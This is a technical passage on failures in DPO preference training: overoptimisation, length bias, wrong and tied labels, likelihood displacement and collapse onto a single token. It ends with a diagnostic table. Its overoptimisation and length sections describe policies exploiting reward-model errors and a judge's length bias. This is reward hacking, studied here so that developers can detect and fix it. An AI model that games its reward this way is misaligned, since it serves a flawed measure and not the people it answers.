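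To see whether and where displacement is happening, the developer should plot the logged chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately for each source. A drop is easier to judge when divided by the number of tokens. A drop of 3 over a 300-token answer is 0.01 per token, which makes each token about 1% less likely on average. The gap between DPO and DPO-Shift in the perplexity test was about 1.45 per token, which is about a factor of four in each token's average probability.

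The developer can only find out where the probability went by sampling answers from the policy. At each checkpoint, they can generate answers to a fixed set of prompts and compute each answer's log-ratio of policy to reference model. The KL measurement already requires both steps. The answers with the highest log-ratios per token have gained the most probability, and reading a few dozen of them will often reveal the problem. The fall in the preferred answer's probability is probably harmless if these answers give the same advice in different words, but it is a problem if they comply with dangerous requests, give wrong results or repeat themselves.

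For safety data, the developer should also count refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. For mathematics and code, the share of correct answers is enough. A sample of 100 prompts would easily reveal a fall as large as Llama's, from 74% to 33%, but detecting a five-point change takes about 600 prompts.

If the answers have become worse, the first steps are to find the source responsible, remove pairs whose two answers have the same label, count the remaining pairs and reset the shares. A lower learning rate is also worth trying before a new loss, because it adds no coefficient to tune. If the chosen answers are better than the model's own, a small SFT term is a reasonable next step. If they are not, reward calibration or DPO-Shift with f between 0.9 and 1 is less likely to teach the model to imitate them.

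## Overoptimisation, long answers and wrong labels

During a DPO run, the loss can keep falling while the policy's answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation and first studied it in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model. Too much optimisation can lower the gold score, because the policy learns to exploit the second model's mistakes.

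DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. Training fits the implicit reward to a limited set of preference pairs, and the policy is by construction optimal for that reward. If the implicit reward overrates an answer outside the data, the policy already gives that answer too much probability.

### Decline within a single pass

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this decline in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries with each of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

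As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell. When β allowed the policy to move far from the reference model, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data. One pass through the data took about 720 updates, so the peak came after about 180, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell less, and hardly at all with IPO. The same pattern appeared with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

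They fitted the win rates with a formula from Gao and colleagues, in which R is the gain in quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that differ between models:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The gain peaks at d* = e^(a/b − 1). At 80% of that distance the policy already has 98% of the maximum gain. At twice the distance it has 61%, and at 2.7 times the distance it has none. If the formula holds, stopping slightly too early loses almost none of the gain. However, a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, and nobody can know a and b before the run.

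*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the early peak on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. A gold reward model both labelled the summaries and judged the results. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants did best after 30 to 40% of the data, then declined over the rest of the two training passes.

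They also explain why DPO's restraint on the policy weakens as training goes on. Write h again for the difference between the two log-ratios. Near h = 0, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx 0.693-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The second term rewards a wider gap and the third limits it. If the answers come from the current policy, the gradient of the third term points in the same direction as that of the KL penalty in RLHF. In an offline dataset the answers come from elsewhere, and the third term increasingly restrains the policy on text it no longer generates, while nothing comparable restrains it on the new answers it has started to generate.

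### Early stopping and other remedies

The basic remedy is to save checkpoints throughout the run and keep the one that produces the best answers. Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, just as it is for choosing settings. In the Pythia runs, neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy was closely related to the win rate for DPO.

The developer therefore has to generate answers at each checkpoint and have them judged against the SFT model's. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. Once it is clear where the win rate peaks, a new run that ends there is worthwhile, because the original run's learning rate had not yet come down at that point.

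The best stopping point also depends on the model and the data. In experiments for *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 delta learning pairs and then stalled or fell. The Pythia runs peaked at about 23,000 pairs.

A score below the SFT model's can have causes other than overoptimisation. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a DPO recipe that caused such a drop in a mixture-of-experts model but not in a dense one. Overoptimisation normally raises scores before lowering them, so if even the first checkpoint scores below the SFT model, a fault in the training setup is more likely.

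Other remedies change the method. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight, which estimates how likely the current policy is to write the two answers compared with the reference model:

$$w=\min\left\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;c\right\}$$

The cap c stops a few pairs from dominating. The displaced pair in the last section had log-ratios of −3 and −10, so its weight is e⁻¹³, or about 0.000002, and it drops out of training. As more pairs drop out, training in effect stops. This prevented the decline at β = 0.01. The gains were smaller in a more ordinary run of one pass at β = 0.05 on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

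*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several small adapters (sets of additional weights), each on a separate part of the data. For each possible answer to a prompt, its method, PEPO, takes the lowest probability given by any of the resulting models, then rescales these minima to sum to 1. Suppose two models give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 (leaving out a correction for each model). The third answer ends up with a low probability because only one model rated it highly. PEPO consistently beat DPO on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well at 34 billion, but it has to run several models for every answer.

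### Why answers get longer

In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the Reddit summaries the difference is 8%. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that after DPO on either dataset, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. They tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values produced longer answers.

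A very small change in token probabilities can double an answer's average length. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of ending its answer at each token, so that its answers average 50 tokens. If the chance falls to 1%, they average 100. For a pair with an 80-token chosen answer and a 50-token rejected one, this widens the margin by only 0.03 when β is 0.1. The pairs in a dataset cover many subjects, and their gradients partly cancel, but every pair with a longer chosen answer pushes down the chance of ending. A slight but consistent bias towards length can therefore add up over a training run.

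The pairs do not show how far this has gone. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and the implicit reward on answers in the dataset, but on the policy's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in smaller models, which probably learn simple features first.

Standard DPO on the dialogues reached its best win rate within the first 10% of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence grew. Park and colleagues attribute the early peak to length and to GPT-4's bias towards long answers. Later experiments support this only in part. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the summarisation runs, the win rate still peaked and then fell, and Nguyen and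 colleagues saw the same on Llama. Preventing long answers therefore does not prevent other forms of overoptimisation.

### Penalising length

Park and colleagues subtract α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeat the DPO derivation. The length of each answer, |y|, enters the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h+\alpha\,|y_w|-\alpha\,|y_l|\Big)$$

If the chosen answer is longer, the length terms account for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. For example, with α = 0.01, a margin of 0.5 and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression inside σ rises to 1 and the gradient weight falls from 0.378 to 0.269. If the chosen answer were 50 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the expression would be 0 and the weight 0.5.

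In the optimal policy, the penalty multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−α/β) for every token. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, ten extra tokens make an answer 0.37 times as likely, other things being equal. Halving β doubles the exponent, so α needs retuning whenever β changes.

The penalty kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length and made no statistically significant difference to win rates at the same β. It did improve win rates when models with similar answer lengths were compared. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% better on dialogue and almost 15% better on summaries. Raising β also shortens answers, but it prevents the policy from learning much else.

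Nguyen and colleagues report less favourable results. On the dialogue data, the length-penalised model had a win rate of 83.9% when judged by their reward model, slightly above DPO's 81.8%, but only 58.0% when judged by GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO. GPT-4's bias towards long answers may explain some of the lower win rate, or the penalty may have removed useful content. People should read a sample of the shortened answers before a developer decides whether to use the penalty.

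*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes likelihood so that extra length counts for less. It reports answers 10 to 40% shorter and better performance. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO also reduce the influence of length. *Olmo 3* controlled length in the preference data, which had a length bias before filtering. This lowered benchmark scores after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning, so a developer who looked only at the scores after DPO would have rejected the better data.

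In a mixture, the length bias may come mainly from one source. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers in each source takes a few minutes. This should be done before increasing any source's share, because increasing the share of a biased source can lengthen answers on every subject.

### Why wrong labels pull so hard

Once the policy has learned to prefer the better answer, a correctly labelled pair has a positive margin m and a low gradient weight, σ(−m), while a similar pair with the wrong label has a negative margin and a high weight. Suppose 20% of the labels in a source are wrong at random, and the policy gives the better answer the same margin in every pair:

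| Margin in favour of the better answer | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a wrong pair | Wrong pairs' share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |

At a margin of 1.39 the two groups cancel. A large model can then lower its loss further only by treating individual pairs differently, which means memorising the wrong labels. This is another reason to make a single pass. An error rate of 20% is plausible, since the reward model used for UltraMix disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in most of the datasets, although some of these disagreements were surely the reward model's errors.

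Label smoothing, introduced earlier as a way to keep margins finite, subtracts ε, the assumed chance that a label is wrong, from every gradient weight, changing it from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a wrong pair at a margin of −3 drops from 0.953 to 0.853, while that of a correct pair at a margin of 2 drops from 0.119 to 0.019. The wrong pair now has 44 times the weight of the correct one, up from 8 times. Smoothing helps later, because it stops the policy from pushing a memorised pair beyond a margin of 2.2, but it does not reduce the relative influence of wrong labels while their margins are still negative.

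Some losses reduce the influence of wrongly labelled pairs. For example, the loss −σ(m) has a weight of σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.045 at −3. It would give little weight to most wrong pairs, but also to the correct pairs that are hardest for the model, which may be the most valuable in the dataset.

It is usually better to find the wrong labels. The developer can train one model on each half of a source and use each to score the other half, so that neither scores pairs it may have memorised. The developer can then send the pairs with the most negative margins to a second judge. Relabelling 200 random pairs from each source also estimates its error rate to within about six percentage points, and the code can use a different ε for each source. Neither smoothing nor a second judge with the same tastes will correct a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers.

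### Ties and ratings

Some pairs contain two equally good answers, so neither label would be right or wrong. A judge who must choose picks almost at random, and DPO then widens the margin in favour of the chosen answer. Discarding ties avoids this but loses the information that the two answers deserve similar rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, but an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 does. It adds a threshold c, and an answer wins only if its advantage is clear enough. With implicit rewards in place of the original strengths, the probabilities for a pair with margin m are

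$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(m-c),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-m-c),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(m-c)-\sigma(-m-c)$$

With c = 1.1, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the first answer wins 71% of the time, the second wins 4%, and 25% of comparisons are ties. The loss is again the negative log-probability of the recorded result. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls its margin towards zero, with a strength of 0.67 at a margin of 2. Ordinary DPO would instead keep widening the margin if the coin toss had picked the first answer.

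If the judge rates each answer, DPO normally discards the size of the gap between the two ratings. To keep it, the developer can turn the gap into a probability p that the higher-rated answer is better:

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad p=\sigma(k\cdot\text{gap})$$

This is label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. The loss is lowest when the margin equals k times the gap. If a second judge agrees with 65% of the labels at a gap of 1, then k is about 0.62. A gap of 4 then gives a target margin of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. The developer should estimate k separately for each source, since one judge may give most answers an 8 while another uses the whole scale.

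### Collapse onto a few tokens

The objective itself causes some loss of variety. In the earlier example with three answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gave the best one almost every time. Raheja and Pochhi describe research in which this kind of narrowing mostly affected groups already underrepresented in the preference data.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a far more extreme failure, in which a model ends up repeating a single token. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by the severity of the consequences. On new situations, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But almost all the text it generated was the fragment "textt", which had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost. When trained with the same loss function, 14 of 17 base models collapsed onto one token or the forms of one word within six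 times the original training budget.

The proposed cause is a shift in the model's final hidden embeddings. Training moved them in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected answers. A shared shift lowers the scores of both answers by similar amounts, so a loss based on their difference barely changes. In four collapsed runs, the shift lowered the log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between the answers by at most 2.7. The shift also raises the score of some token at every position. If the increase exceeds the lead of the base model's top token, the raised token can become the most likely one.

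Li and colleagues tested this explanation by manipulating the shift:

- They added it to an untrained copy of the base model, which then repeated the same token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length had no such effect.
- They subtracted half of its effect on the token scores while a collapsed model was generating. The share of degenerate answers fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.
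- They removed it from the calculation of the rejected answers' loss during training, and the main Llama-2 run no longer collapsed.

This is strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse, at least in the models they tested. It is less clear how much DPO users need to worry. Most of the collapsed runs used a loss that averages log-probabilities per token, has no reference model and sets β very low. Li and colleagues compare losses by the gap per token at which they almost stop pushing, meaning a gradient weight of about 1% of its starting value. The table gives results on UltraFeedback for Llama-2-7B, except for the two rows that start from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. The basic budget is about three quarters of a pass, and the win rate compares each model with its starting point according to a reward model:

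| Loss | Budget | Gap per token | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT model | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from an SFT model | 3× | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
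| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO did not collapse even with three times the budget. It sums its log-ratios over the whole answer, so each token has to change only slightly to bring the loss close to its minimum. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference, so the reference model does not explain why standard DPO was stable.

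The second row is a warning for users of length-normalised DPO, because it is essentially that method with β = 0.12. Anyone who copied the usual β of 0.1 from standard DPO would be running almost the same experiment. With Tülu 3's β of 5, which Li and colleagues did not test, the same calculation gives a gap of about 1 per token, between the gaps for standard DPO and SimPO.

SimPO also damaged models without causing a collapse. Base models trained with it often produced strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition does not detect. Across 17 runs, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. Most of these runs used only one random seed, and most started from base models, whereas developers normally run DPO after SFT.

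Developers may be able to spot a collapse before it happens. In seven of nine models with regular snapshots, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the shift raised most, in one case 1,200 steps ahead, though Li and colleagues only checked this after the runs had finished. Penalising the shift during training prevented collapse in four models at up to three times the basic budget, with little loss of ranking accuracy. For most developers, a higher β and a shorter run are easier to try first.

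### Finding the cause of a bad run

Several of these failures can occur together, so the checks in this table are worth running separately for each source:

| Failure | Signal | Check that confirms it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | KL divergence keeps rising after the win rate has peaked | Judge answers from several checkpoints on the same prompts; an earlier one wins clearly | Keep the earlier checkpoint, then try a shorter run |
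| Length bias | Answers grow steadily longer | Compare answers of similar length; most of the improvement disappears | Balance the lengths in the source responsible, then add a length penalty |
| Wrong labels | Low held-out accuracy on one source, with many strongly negative margins | Have a second judge relabel those pairs without seeing the original labels | Correct or remove them, then set ε for that source |
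| Ties labelled as preferences | Margins grow on training pairs but stay near zero on held-out pairs | Repeat the judgments with the answers in the opposite order; many verdicts change | Remove the ties or use a loss that models them |
| Likelihood displacement | Chosen answers become less likely | Read the sampled answers that gained the most probability; they are worse | Remove pairs whose two answers have the same label |
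| Vocabulary collapse | One token or word takes a growing share of the output | Measure repetition, and check how likely the starting model finds the new answers | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise β |
| Faulty setup | The first checkpoint is already worse than the SFT model | Check that the first loss is 0.693, then repeat a short run on a model known to work | Correct the code or settings before changing the data |
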